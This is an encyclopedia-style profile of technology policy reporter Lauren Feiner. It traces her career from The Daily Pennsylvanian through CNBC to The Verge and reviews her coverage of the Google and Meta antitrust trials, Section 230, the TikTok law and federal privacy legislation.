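# Lauren Feiner: technology policy reporter at CNBC and The Verge

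## Career from the Daily Pennsylvanian to CNBC and The Verge

Lauren Feiner is an American journalist who covers how Washington regulates technology companies. She started out at The Daily Pennsylvanian, the University of Pennsylvania's independent student newspaper, which she edited during the 2016 presidential election. She joined CNBC in 2018 and moved from there to The Verge, a technology news site, where she has been senior policy reporter since January 2024.

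Feiner covers technology policy, meaning what Congress, the courts, federal agencies and state legislatures do about technology companies. In the first half of June 2026, her stories ranged from a Supreme Court ruling on fines for phone carriers to a fight over the gas turbines that power a data center in Mississippi. Her Verge author page, *Lauren Feiner*, still listed her as senior policy reporter in the middle of that month. It says she covers "the intersection of Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill" from Washington, and The Verge was already using the same biography in July 2024. In December 2025 The Verge listed four people under policy: Feiner, the editor Adi Robertson, the reporter Gaby Del Valle and the senior AI reporter Hayden Field. Feiner also writes about AI legislation.

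### Student journalism at Penn

Feiner has a bachelor's degree in communication. *The Verge hires Feiner as senior policy reporter* (Roush, 2024), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, does not give the year of the degree, but according to Feiner's farewell column for the student paper, she finished her studies in spring 2017.

Most of what Feiner wrote for The Daily Pennsylvanian was ordinary campus news. She covered a power outage that reached the local grocery store, a shooting that wounded two police officers, hundreds of flyers about rape culture that students woke up to one morning, and Joe Biden's visit to campus for lunch with his granddaughter. She also wrote a longer piece on an hour-long interview with Martin Baron, who had led The Boston Globe's coverage of sexual abuse by Catholic priests. She and a fellow student, Leopold Spohngellert, hosted a podcast for the paper.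 One episode discussed the phrase "safe space" through the history of Du Bois College House, a Penn residence, and others covered dating apps and finding a job after graduation.

By early 2016, Feiner was putting The Daily Pennsylvanian before her coursework. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2016) visited the newsroom that March and described her as an aspiring journalist. She told its reporter that getting a B-plus instead of an A-minus made no real difference to her. Many of her colleagues had other career plans; the news photo editor, a biology major, called the work "nice, for now."

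Feiner was editor-in-chief by October 2016, and her term probably ran for that calendar year. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023) lists its student board's term as January to December, and by her own account she was still getting the paper out on election night in November.

Feiner's editorship coincided with the presidential campaign of Donald Trump, who had transferred to Penn's Wharton School after two years at Fordham University and graduated in 1968. He cited the degree constantly on the campaign trail. Feiner had written the paper's first article about his possible candidacy in 2015, a brief item on his exploratory committee. On 31 October 2016 Poynter (2016), the website of a nonprofit institute that trains journalists, interviewed her about how the coverage had developed since then. The interview remains her fullest account of how she ran the paper. The interviewer, Melody Kramer, had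 been a columnist at the Daily Pennsylvanian and thought its Trump stories good enough for any national publication, so her questions are friendly.

Many of Feiner's reporters wanted to write about politics, but almost nobody would turn to a college newspaper for national political news when The New York Times was available. So the editors asked themselves, in her words, "What can we do that the Times can't?" and whom they could reach that the Times could not. Her answer was to cover Trump's years at Penn, his current ties to the university, and the gap between how the campus saw him and how he used his degree. She said most students opposed him, while he associated himself closely with the school.

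The paper did a lot of reporting that only a campus paper had reason to do. In 2015 the editors had a reporter contact Trump's old classmates, many of whom did not remember him. Reporters later covered alumni who denounced him, profiled several students who supported him, and examined what his campaign remarks meant for the discussion of sexual assault at colleges. The paper also looked into whether he had given Penn money, and Feiner remarked that no buildings there were named after him, even though he was rich and often cited his degree. Two reporters were assigned to the election beat, and others contributed when the election overlapped with their own beats. On the day of the interview, one of them was writing about Trump's student debt plan.

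The interview gives conflicting accounts of whether the staff had searched the paper's archives for material on Trump. Kramer wrote in her introduction that they had combed old issues to trace his relationship with Penn. But when asked whether anyone had searched the archives for newsworthy material from his student days or the decades after, Feiner replied that this was "not an angle we've covered yet" and that she hoped to get to it in the following weeks. The earlier search may have been narrow, or may have taken place before Feiner was in charge. As editor, she was more likely than Kramer to know what the staff had yet to do.

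Money also limited the paper's coverage. The paper had just cut one print edition a week. It spent some of its travel budget on the primaries, and reporters then covered what they could reach cheaply. Luckily, the Democratic convention was in Philadelphia that summer, so students could sleep at home or stay with friends.

The paper's joint endorsement of Hillary Clinton in mid-October 2016 got more attention than an ordinary editorial would have. The Daily Pennsylvanian's Opinion Board signed it with the editorial board of The Wellesley News, the student paper at Wellesley College in Massachusetts, which Clinton had attended. By Feiner's account, a copy editor, Lucien Wang, walked into her office and suggested approaching the Wellesley paper. She liked the idea but doubted that Wellesley would agree. The Opinion Board then arranged the endorsement. Feiner told Kramer that everyone on campus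 expected the Penn paper to endorse Clinton, but that a joint endorsement by the student papers of both candidates' colleges made a stronger statement. The endorsement is poor evidence of Feiner's own politics, because it was an institutional decision that the Opinion Board carried out.

The opinion pages had the same problem as the news pages, but worse, because Trump was an easy subject. The opinion editor eventually limited how many columns each columnist could write about him or the election, and looked for pieces that drew on being a student at Penn.

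On election night in 2016, a story under Feiner's byline reported that, as of 11:45 p.m., The New York Times gave Trump a better than 95 percent chance of winning. She recalled that night the following spring in her farewell column, *Senior Column by Lauren Feiner*, subtitled "Part student, part journalist." While the world watched Trump's unexpected victory, she wrote, "I had one mission: to put out a paper." The Daily Pennsylvanian's *2017 Graduation Issue* (2017), dated 12 May, included farewell columns by eleven outgoing editors and managers.

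### CNBC

Feiner's work between graduating in 2017 and joining CNBC in 2018 is less certain. *Lauren Feiner Departing CNBC*, a news item on the broadcasting industry site Barrett Media, reports that she worked for a podcast company called Indicative and hosted a podcast at the student newspaper. Her student episodes confirm the second claim. The first relies on Barrett Media alone, since neither Roush nor her Verge biography mentions Indicative. The job is plausible because it would fit between her graduation and CNBC, and she had hosted a podcast as a student.

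According to Roush, Feiner began at CNBC as a general assignment technology reporter. By the end of her time there, she was covering technology policy. The move seems to have been gradual. Qwoted's *Lauren Feiner*, a profile in a database that connects journalists with expert sources, records 76 of her CNBC articles. Their most common subjects include coronavirus, unemployment benefits, Uber and Lyft, as well as competition law, the House Judiciary Committee and Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

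The list has no dates, but several of its subjects fit events of 2020. President Trump signed an executive order on Section 230 that May. In July a House Judiciary subcommittee questioned Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, all on the list, about their companies' market power. In August California won a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft over their drivers' employment status, and the list includes "California" and "preliminary injunction". If those matches are right, Feiner was already writing a fair amount about policy two years into the job, along with company news and the pandemic.

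By autumn 2023 there was little else. Prowly's *Lauren Feiner*, an entry in a media database for publicists, gives 21 of her CNBC headlines from those months, and twenty of them concern a court, a regulator, a legislature or some other part of government. (The exception is about Meta's enforcement of its misinformation rules.) Several are easy to date from the events they report:

- 24 October 2023: 42 attorneys general sue Meta over features of Facebook and Instagram and their effect on young users.
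- 30 October 2023: President Biden issues an executive order on AI.
- 7 November 2023: Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testifies that the company failed to protect teenagers.

Several more headlines cover technology executives' testimony at that autumn's Google search trial. One, about Uber and Lyft's $328 million settlement of wage-theft allegations in New York, recalls the range of her earlier coverage, though this was a law enforcement story. Prowly lists her job as "Tech Policy Reporter/News Associate." News associate is usually a junior post in American newsrooms, so that part of the title may be left over from her first years at the network.

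Accounts differ on where she did this work. Barrett Media wrote that she joined CNBC in 2018 for a role in Washington. The National Press Foundation's *NPF Selects 20 Journalists for ‘Your Body, Their Data?’ Fellowship* (2022) lists her among the fellows as "Lauren Feiner | CNBC | New York." In January 2024, Roush wrote that she was "currently" in Washington.

That entry evidently records where Feiner worked rather than her employer's address, since the foundation's list also puts an NPR reporter in California, although NPR has its headquarters in Washington, and a writer for IEEE Spectrum, a New York magazine, in Pennsylvania. Feiner therefore most likely started at CNBC in New York, was still there in late 2022, and moved to Washington within the next fourteen months. Her coverage in autumn 2023 is consistent with her having moved by then, since it included the Google trial and a gathering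 of more than 100 mayors, both in Washington. Barrett Media, writing as she left CNBC, probably gave her last location there as the place where she started.

The fellowship was a training course on privacy and the "Internet of Bodies," a term for connected devices worn on or placed inside the body that collect data about it. It ran in Washington from 29 November to 1 December 2022 for twenty journalists from 19 newsrooms. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, and Medtronic, a medical device maker, paid for it. Medtronic had a commercial interest in the subject, but the foundation stated that it alone was responsible for the content.

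Roush also reports that Feiner has moderated at State of the Net, an annual internet policy conference in Washington, and been a guest on SiriusXM radio, MSNBC, NBC LX and NBC News NOW. The three television channels were sister outlets of CNBC while she worked there, and networks commonly feature one another's specialists.

Feiner said she left CNBC because of job cuts. "I recently learned my role was impacted by cuts," she wrote on X on her last day, in a post that Barrett Media quoted. She added that she was sad to leave her colleagues, did not know what came next, and would welcome leads and advice on freelancing. Barrett Media included no comment from CNBC.

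The item gives Feiner's last day as a Friday but omits the date. She was still covering Béjar's testimony for CNBC on Tuesday 7 November 2023, and Roush announced her new job on Monday 29 January 2024. Her last day was therefore no earlier than 10 November and no later than 26 January, which is consistent with the "5 years" she mentioned in her post. Any freelancing she did in between lasted less than three months.

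### Reported articles and short posts at The Verge

The Verge hired Feiner as a senior reporter for technology policy, the same beat she had covered at CNBC. The form of her work changed, though, because The Verge publishes two distinct kinds of item under a reporter's name.

Feiner has written full-length reported articles for The Verge. "Even the lawmakers behind the TikTok ban have no idea what's going on" is about members of Congress who voted for the ban and kept quiet about what became of it. In June 2026, she wrote another when New York's legislature passed a one-year ban on new data centers.

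A short post is an item of a few sentences that often relays another outlet's report with credit. Feiner's author page lists short posts and articles together, and the quickest way to tell them apart is by headline, since a short post's is usually a complete sentence ending in a full stop, which article headlines lack. On its politics page in December 2025, The Verge also labelled some short posts "External Link," including Feiner's on the failure of a year-end attempt to override state AI laws.

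Not every item on Feiner's author page at The Verge is her own discovery. In four of nine short posts listed there in early and mid-June 2026, she relays news that another outlet broke, and she names the outlet each time (Nextgov/FCW, NOTUS, Politico and The Washington Post). Citing Politico, for example, she reported in two sentences that two members of Congress were releasing a 269-page draft bill on AI. In the other five, she summarises public events such as a Supreme Court decision, a Justice Department filing and a lawsuit by Google. She may well have read the ruling or the complaint herself, but it is seldom possible to tell from a post of fifty words.

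The tone is looser too, and allows asides that a news article would normally leave out. When she shared Nextgov/FCW's report that the federal cybersecurity agency had finally gained access to a new AI model built for security work, she commented that it was "just a little late," since everyone else had moved on to a newer dispute.

A short story can still be original reporting. In a one-paragraph post for The Verge, Feiner reported that 26 groups, including the advocacy organisations Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project, were objecting to proposed cuts at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The groups feared that a clause in the spending bill would undo a recent law that let the division raise money from merger filing fees. They had given their letter exclusively to The Verge, so the news was original to the outlet, although it came from groups promoting a cause.

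## Antitrust reporting: the Google and Meta trials

When the 26 groups wrote to defend the Antitrust Division's budget in March 2024, the division was pursuing two lawsuits against Google. Feiner covered the 2023 trial in the older case, over search, for CNBC and followed the case to its remedies phase in 2025. That spring she also attended the trial in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, tried to break up Meta.

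### Paid defaults and the Google search trial

Google pays Apple, other phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine on new phones and browsers. The Justice Department argued that these contracts keep competitors from ever becoming a serious threat. A search engine without default placement gets few searches, so it learns little about what users want, its results stay worse than Google's, and device makers have no reason to choose it. When the trial opened on 12 September 2023, the department's lawyer Kenneth Dintzer told the court that Google's scale "hermetically seals it from competition," according to Axios' *Google, DOJ kick off biggest tech antitrust trial in decades* (2023).

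Google answered that people can easily change a default and that manufacturers want the best search engine. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the payments on the stand that October. Wiseman (2023) put the payments at $26 billion in an Associated Press report, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai swears under oath*, and wrote that Pichai justified them partly as a way to nudge device makers to make security upgrades.

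Feiner was covering the trial for CNBC, so other people wrote The Verge's stories about it. Robertson, for example, wrote the preview of testimony by Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services.

Feiner's first major article on the case for The Verge, *Multibillion-dollar Apple deal looms large in Google antitrust trial*, covered the first day of closing arguments in May 2024. She explained that dominance alone does not violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against monopolization, and that the government also had to prove Google used its dominance to shut out competitors. There was no jury, so Judge Amit Mehta's questions were the best available clue to the result, and Feiner focused the article on them.

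Several of those questions were unfavourable to the government, although Mehta seemed to accept its definition of the market as general search engines, which excludes specialised sites such as Yelp. He told Dintzer he was "struggling" to conclude that Google's product had got worse over ten years for lack of competition. He also wondered whether offering less privacy than DuckDuckGo was simply a reasonable business decision. Dintzer replied that some of Google's choices looked arbitrary, such as keeping search data for 18 months when most users preferred two months or less.

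Mehta asked why the entry of Neeva, a search startup that had since failed, did not show that the barriers were fairly low. Dintzer answered that Neeva had relied on Microsoft's Bing for many of its results, and that the difficulty of reaching users was itself a barrier. When Google argued its side, Mehta challenged it by pointing out that search is enormously profitable, yet he could count only two new competitors in about a decade, Neeva and DuckDuckGo.

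Mehta was hardest on Google over its deal with Apple. The 2023 trial had revealed that Google gives Apple 36 percent of the search advertising revenue it earns through Safari, Apple's browser. Feiner cited an earlier New York Times report that put the payment at about $18 billion in 2021. Mehta reasoned that a competitor would have to match Google's quality and also pay Apple that much or more. He knew of one case in 15 years in which a rival had displaced Google as a default, when Yahoo briefly replaced it on Mozilla's Firefox. He also recalled Cue's testimony that Microsoft could not have won the Apple deal at any price, and asked, "How is that a competitive marketplace?"

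Google's lawyer, John Schmidtlein, said that Apple had compared Bing with Google and picked the better product. He argued that Google had to keep competing because Apple could leave whenever the agreement expired. He added that default contracts left nearly 40 percent of the market open. Mehta was not satisfied and asked whether the people who wrote the Sherman Act would be concerned if a challenger needed that much capital.

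Feiner wrote that Judge Mehta "held his cards close to his chest." The Associated Press report on the same hearing, *‘Google is winning because it’s better,’ lawyer tells antitrust judge* (Santana, 2024), was less cautious. It opened with Mehta's repeated indications that a formidable new search engine would struggle to emerge, which was a better guide to the outcome. Feiner's account is more useful for understanding where the government's case was weak.

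In August 2024, Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, but left what the company must change to a second trial. Feiner reported the decision in *Judge rules that Google ‘is a monopolist’ in US antitrust case* and attached the full opinion.

### AI companies and the remedies

AI was a side argument in May 2024, when Schmidtlein said that heavy investment in it would change how people use websites and Mehta replied that "my determination here is about today." It had become central by April 2025, when Feiner previewed the remedies trial in *Google is in more danger than ever of being broken up*. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, share search data with competitors, end its exclusionary deals and notify officials of new AI investments. It had originally wanted Google to sell its existing AI investments as well, but dropped that demand after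 President Trump took office. The government worried that AI could become a major way of searching, and that Google could use it to regain any monopoly the court took away.

Executives of AI companies also testified, and their companies had a good deal to gain. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said his company would be interested in buying Chrome. Fortune noted that OpenAI had its own search product but had trouble getting it in front of people, a problem a popular browser would solve. An executive of Perplexity, an AI search startup, testified that Google's exclusivity deals had effectively stopped Motorola from preinstalling Perplexity's app. Perplexity announced a deal with Motorola soon afterwards, and its chief executive told The Verge that the deal could not have happened without the government's case, according to The Daily Upside. The Motorola account is stronger evidence for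 the government because it describes a particular deal that Google's contracts blocked, while the interest in Chrome mainly shows that a sale would have found buyers.

Feiner was one of several people covering this trial for The Verge. Adi Robertson, Wes Davis and David Pierce wrote most of the short posts in *US v. Google*. Pierce was in the courtroom for the opening, where he thought Mehta seemed sceptical about selling Chrome. He also covered Pichai, who testified that forced sharing of Google's search data would make its research spending "unviable." Davis relayed Bloomberg's reports. Robertson listened to the closing arguments by phone and reported that the judge questioned why a chatbot such as Google's Gemini should count as search, since the first trial had not discussed AI as a market. The government's lawyer, David Dahlquist, called AI a new gateway to search. Feiner appears to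 have written *Yahoo wants to buy Chrome*, an article from the trial's first week.

Mehta did not make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on revenue sharing, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states in the case want Google banned from paying for default placement on phones. They argue in a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* that without a ban, Google can buy its next defaults "with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

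Google wants the D.C. Circuit to reverse the monopoly finding itself. It argues that competing on the merits can never break antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out Mehta's order, and Google complains that the government's proposals go beyond anything he imagined (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

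Feiner's April 2025 preview also covered the Justice Department's other case against Google, over the technology that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, had just found that Google illegally tied together DFP, the software publishers use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, the exchange that sells it. She rejected the claim about tools for advertisers. Feiner expected the remedies to be more straightforward than in the search case, because the government could reasonably ask Google to split off one or both products. The government did ask for a breakup, but Brinkema refused in a decision made public on 16 September 2026 and ordered Google to open up its ad technology instead. The department welcomed that order but kept open the option of an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Publishers suing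 Google in New York say Google's own appeal should not delay their trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

The danger in Feiner's headline has not materialized so far. She was more careful in the article itself, warning that both judges might choose milder measures and recalling that Microsoft lost its monopoly case 25 years earlier without being broken up. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complained that two judges found that Google had broken the law but let it keep its competitive weapons. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs for the government in both cases.

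### FTC v. Meta

The FTC claimed that Meta had illegally monopolized a market for "personal social networking services," and its case centred on the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg heard the case from mid-April to late May 2025, in the same building as the Google remedies trial.

Feiner described the testimony in her June 2025 essay for The Verge, *Inside the courthouse reshaping the future of the internet*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, praised Instagram's success. A week later, Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram and then worked for Zuckerberg, described him as a jealous boss. Lawyers confronted a TikTok executive with statements the company had made while fighting a US ban in 2024. Other evidence showed that Facebook executives feared in the early 2010s that Google would buy WhatsApp and bundle it with Android.

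Boasberg dismissed the case later in 2025, ruling that Meta is not a monopoly. The FTC appealed, and in October 2026 it was still pressing the D.C. Circuit to revive the suit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Much of the dispute is about how the market is defined. Meta told the court that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If people mostly see strangers' posts there, TikTok is a plausible substitute, and a market limited to keeping up with friends is too narrow. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also disputed the FTC's account of social media competition, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

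The federal agencies have failed three times to break up a large technology company, twice with Google and once with Meta, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### Six weeks in one courthouse

Feiner's May 2024 article covers one day in one courtroom. Her first-person essay, written after six weeks at the E. Barrett Prettyman Courthouse in Washington, describes how lawyers in a nearby room argued about whether President Trump could fire two FTC commissioners while the agency's lawyers called witnesses against Meta. A report on the day's testimony would have had little reason to mention this dispute, but it matters for understanding the agency that brought the case.

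The essay also describes the judges well. During the Meta trial, Boasberg was also handling challenges to the Trump administration's deportation flights, and Trump had called for his impeachment. According to Feiner, he used a lunch break in the trial to file a ruling that found probable cause to hold the administration in criminal contempt. In the courtroom he was calm, often with his head in his hand, and only occasionally urged a lawyer to move on. She thought his interventions showed a deep understanding of the case. These details are weak evidence of how he would rule, and she did not try to predict his decision.

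Part of the essay describes how reporters get news out of the courthouse. They preferred a media room with a video feed because electronics are banned in the courtrooms. On days without one, Feiner ran up several flights of spiral stairs and took notes by hand from the back rows. Mehta once paused the trial for a criminal hearing, and reporters waiting for a Google witness briefly wondered which executive the man in a prison jumpsuit stepping into the box was. On the fourth day of the Meta trial, Feiner learned of Brinkema's advertising ruling from a New York Times alert on her way back from the bathroom. By the time she reached the media room, several competitors were already writing about it in the hallway.

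Feiner's most interesting observation drew on both trials. Facebook's old fear about WhatsApp and Android looked "prescient" to her in light of the Google case, since Google had cemented its position in search by making Android phone makers preinstall its search engine. The connection is reasonable but limited. The search case shows that Google had the means to push a messaging app onto phones, but because Google did not buy WhatsApp, the case doesn't establish whether it would have done so or whether users would have stayed.

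Feiner ended her piece with two possible outcomes and did not choose between them. The Microsoft case, heard in the same courthouse in 1998, is widely credited with making room for companies like Google, and this round of cases might do the same for newer companies. Or, she wrote, the government could be back in court in a decade or two, accusing those newer companies of blocking competitors.

### The antitrust budget letter

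Feiner's post on the budget letter, *Can antitrust cases against Google and Apple be won on a budget?*, appeared on 6 March 2024. It linked to the letter, which the American Economic Liberties Project (2024), one of the signers, put on its website. The signers, who included several farm groups as well as technology campaigners, addressed the letter to President Biden, his chief economic adviser and the leaders of both parties in Congress. They were defending the 2022 fee law. They wrote that the Justice Department's antitrust division had about 230 fewer employees in early 2023 than in 1979, citing its head, Jonathan Kanter.

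Feiner was the first to report the letter, but the dispute was already public. A day earlier, 31 members of Congress had objected to the same provision in two letters, and The American Prospect (2024) put the cut at $45 million. The link to Apple in her headline wasn't new either, since the groups had cited a New York Times report that the fee law was critical to the department's planned suit against the company. The exclusive mainly gave readers early access to the document. Shortly before, 19 groups had given Feiner another letter first, asking regulators to investigate Walmart's $2.3 billion purchase of the television maker Vizio. The Open Markets Institute signed both of the groups' letters.

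The groups lost the budget fight. In April 2024, 36 organisations asked Congress to leave the restriction out of the following year's bill, in a letter published by Consumer Reports (2024). Despite the budget loss, the Justice Department had announced its suit against Apple in March. Feiner posted from the press conference, where Attorney General Merrick Garland accused Apple of illegally keeping its smartphone monopoly. The case has not yet gone to trial.

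## Platform regulation reporting: Section 230, TikTok and privacy law

Besides antitrust, Feiner covers the rules for how technology companies handle users' posts and personal data. Such laws often raise free speech issues under the First Amendment.

### Section 230 and the NetChoice cases

Feiner frequently reported on Section 230 at CNBC. The law has two main parts. The first stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of something another person supplied, so the victim of a libellous Facebook post can sue its author but generally not Facebook. The second protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith. According to the Congressional Research Service, the immunity has several exceptions and does not cover content that a service developed itself.

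In May 2023, while Feiner was at CNBC, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a lawsuit against Twitter, Facebook and Google could not go forward. The family of a victim of a 2017 Islamic State attack had sued the companies for letting the group use their platforms. Based on that decision, the justices sent Gonzalez v. Google, a separate case about Section 230, back to a lower court without ruling on the provision's scope, Howe (2023) reported in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*.

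About a month after Feiner moved to The Verge, the Supreme Court heard two cases about the opposite complaint, that platforms remove too much. In 2021, Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms filter, prioritize and label their users' posts, according to the summary in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued to block both laws. Feiner previewed the argument in *The Supreme Court is about to decide the future of online speech*, presenting the issue as whether the law can require social media companies to host users' speech.

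These were First Amendment cases, but the platforms' critics could also draw on Section 230. The law settles who is liable for a post, and its second part was clearly written with the expectation that services would take things down. This weakens the critics' argument that it is odd for Facebook to claim a publisher's right to choose among its users' posts if it is not the publisher of those posts.

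Robertson and Feiner posted updates throughout the argument on 26 February 2024. Robertson reported that the Texas solicitor general, Aaron Nielson, cited legal scholars who feared that striking down his state's law could make it impossible to regulate technology companies at all. Robertson noted that the same scholars called the law "dangerous." Feiner covered an exchange between Justice Elena Kagan and Elizabeth Prelogar, the US solicitor general, about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must carry all traffic equally. The federal government supported both net neutrality and the platforms' right to moderate, so Prelogar had to explain why the two cases differed. The difference is roughly that an internet provider passes data along while a social media site selects content.

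In her article on the argument, Feiner wrote that the justices seemed largely sceptical of the laws' most sweeping provisions but looked for ways to rule without giving either side everything it wanted. Her reading proved right on 1 July 2024, when the Court threw out the lower court rulings in both cases and sent them back. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had not properly analysed whether the Texas law violated the First Amendment on its face, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *NetChoice, LLC v. Paxton*. To win such a challenge, NetChoice had to show that a law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones, but nobody had worked out what all the uses were, including whether the laws cover private messages or only the main feed. The majority also said that choosing what appears in a feed is protected expression, which helped the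 platforms in later cases.

Section 230 is still in force, but in December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to end it unless Congress renews it. In a statement released by Senator Lindsey Graham's office (2025), Peter Welch, one of the sponsors, said the largest technology companies had used Section 230 as a shield when their platforms harmed people. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported in 2026 that the bill had not reached the Senate floor. The sponsors were encouraged when a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children.

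### The TikTok law

In April 2024, President Biden signed a law that gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. After that date, app stores that still carried TikTok would face fines of $5,000 for each user who accessed it.

The government argued on security grounds that China could use the data TikTok collects to build profiles of Americans, including people who only appear in a user's contact list, and could secretly change what the app recommends. TikTok and a group of its creators answered that the law violated their freedom of speech. The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the law on 6 December 2024 and then refused to delay it, according to FOX6's *TikTok US ban*. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025.

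Feiner wrote many of the posts in The Verge's live blog of the hearing, *Tiktok ban supreme court oral arguments*. Prelogar, who had defended the platforms' editorial freedom a year earlier, defended the TikTok law. Feiner reported that Prelogar said readers of a foreign-owned newspaper know it may carry its owner's views, while social media users expect to see each other's speech and may not realise that someone is manipulating the selection. Justice Neil Gorsuch thought the government was being "paternalistic" and asked whether the normal remedy for bad speech was more speech. He was also uneasy about the government's use of secret evidence.

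The justices had the most trouble with the claim that the law was neutral about content. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson told Prelogar she was "still struggling" with it, since the government seemed to fear that a Chinese-owned TikTok would show people different things. Prelogar replied that the law did not dictate any mix of content after a sale. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that limits on using ByteDance's algorithm did depend on content. But she also summarised the government's best answer, that TikTok cannot run the algorithm without sharing the data the government worried about.

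Feiner also reported the response of TikTok's lawyer, Noel Francisco, to the data argument. He said that the Chinese-linked shopping apps Shein and Temu also collect plenty of data, but Congress had left them out. Her posts thus covered the main arguments from both sides.

Her article that afternoon, *TikTok still seems headed for a ban after its Supreme Court arguments*, focused more on what would happen next. Her main source was Matthew Schettenhelm, a litigation analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who lowered his estimate of TikTok's chance of winning from 30 percent before the hearing to 20 percent afterwards. He doubted that a loss for TikTok would endanger American social media companies, because the argument had centred on foreign ownership. Gautam Hans, a law professor at Cornell, also expected the court to uphold the law, but he called such a ruling "a very slippery slope" and doubted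 that the distinction between foreign and domestic owners would hold.

Feiner's two outside experts disagreed about the consequences, but neither made the case for the law. The article also says little about why the government considered TikTok dangerous, so readers had to get that from the live blog.

The article discussed at length whether President-elect Trump could save TikTok by promising not to enforce the law. Sotomayor pointed out that Apple and Google would still be breaking the law, and Prelogar said the government has five years to bring a case, so the administration after Trump's could fine them. Schettenhelm put the potential liability in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But earlier that day, Feiner had posted Prelogar's statement that companies relying on a president's promise would have "strong due process arguments" against any penalty. The article left out this statement,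 although it was the best reason to think the promise might work.

Feiner also talked to creators who had joined the lawsuit or come to support it. Tiffany Cianci, who had camped in her van outside the Court since 2 a.m., said she did not think the justices had made up their minds. Tim Martin, a plaintiff, said he was "very excited and optimistic."

A week later, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them, holding that the law did not violate the First Amendment. The justices relied on concerns about data collection, so they did not decide whether the fear of manipulation was a good enough reason on its own. They also rejected the comparison with other apps, because TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the amount of sensitive data it gathers justified treating it differently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds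 Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025).

TikTok shut down in the US on the night of 18 January and began to return about half a day later, thanking Trump for "providing the necessary clarity." Wes Davis reported for The Verge that the app was at first still missing from Apple's App Store. Apple and Google waited until February to restore it, which suggests they took seriously the risk Schettenhelm described. Trump postponed enforcement several times that year. During this long delay, Feiner wrote about the silence of the law's supporters in Congress.

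In December 2025, TikTok signed an agreement to move its American business into a joint venture whose investors include Oracle and MGX, an Emirati investment company, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025). ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law treats a company with owners from an adversary country as foreign-controlled. By July 2026, government lawyers had concluded that the Trump administration could use TikTok again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). Techdirt, a blog that had always considered the ban a moral panic, scorned the lawyers' reading of the word "owned."

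### The American Privacy Rights Act

The TikTok law did little for privacy in general. During the Supreme Court hearing, the creators' lawyer said that TikTok could keep all the data it had gathered even if it were banned, whereas a proper data law would make it delete that data. In the live blog, Robertson called for a federal data privacy law.

Congress had come fairly close to passing a federal privacy law in 2024. That April, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers released the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Earlier bills had won bipartisan support and then stalled. Legislators disagreed about how far a federal law should override state laws and whether people should be able to sue companies themselves, according to *American Privacy Rights Act*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Cantwell had opposed the previous bill because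 she thought its enforcement was too weak, so her sponsorship of this one was a good sign.

A new draft of the American Privacy Rights Act in June 2024 removed two sections, according to Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). One would have prohibited companies from collecting or using personal data in ways that could discriminate. The other would have required them to evaluate the design of certain algorithms and assess their impact. An impact assessment is a study of what harm a system may do and to whom. A lender might discover that its software turns down applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods, even though the software has no data on anyone's race.

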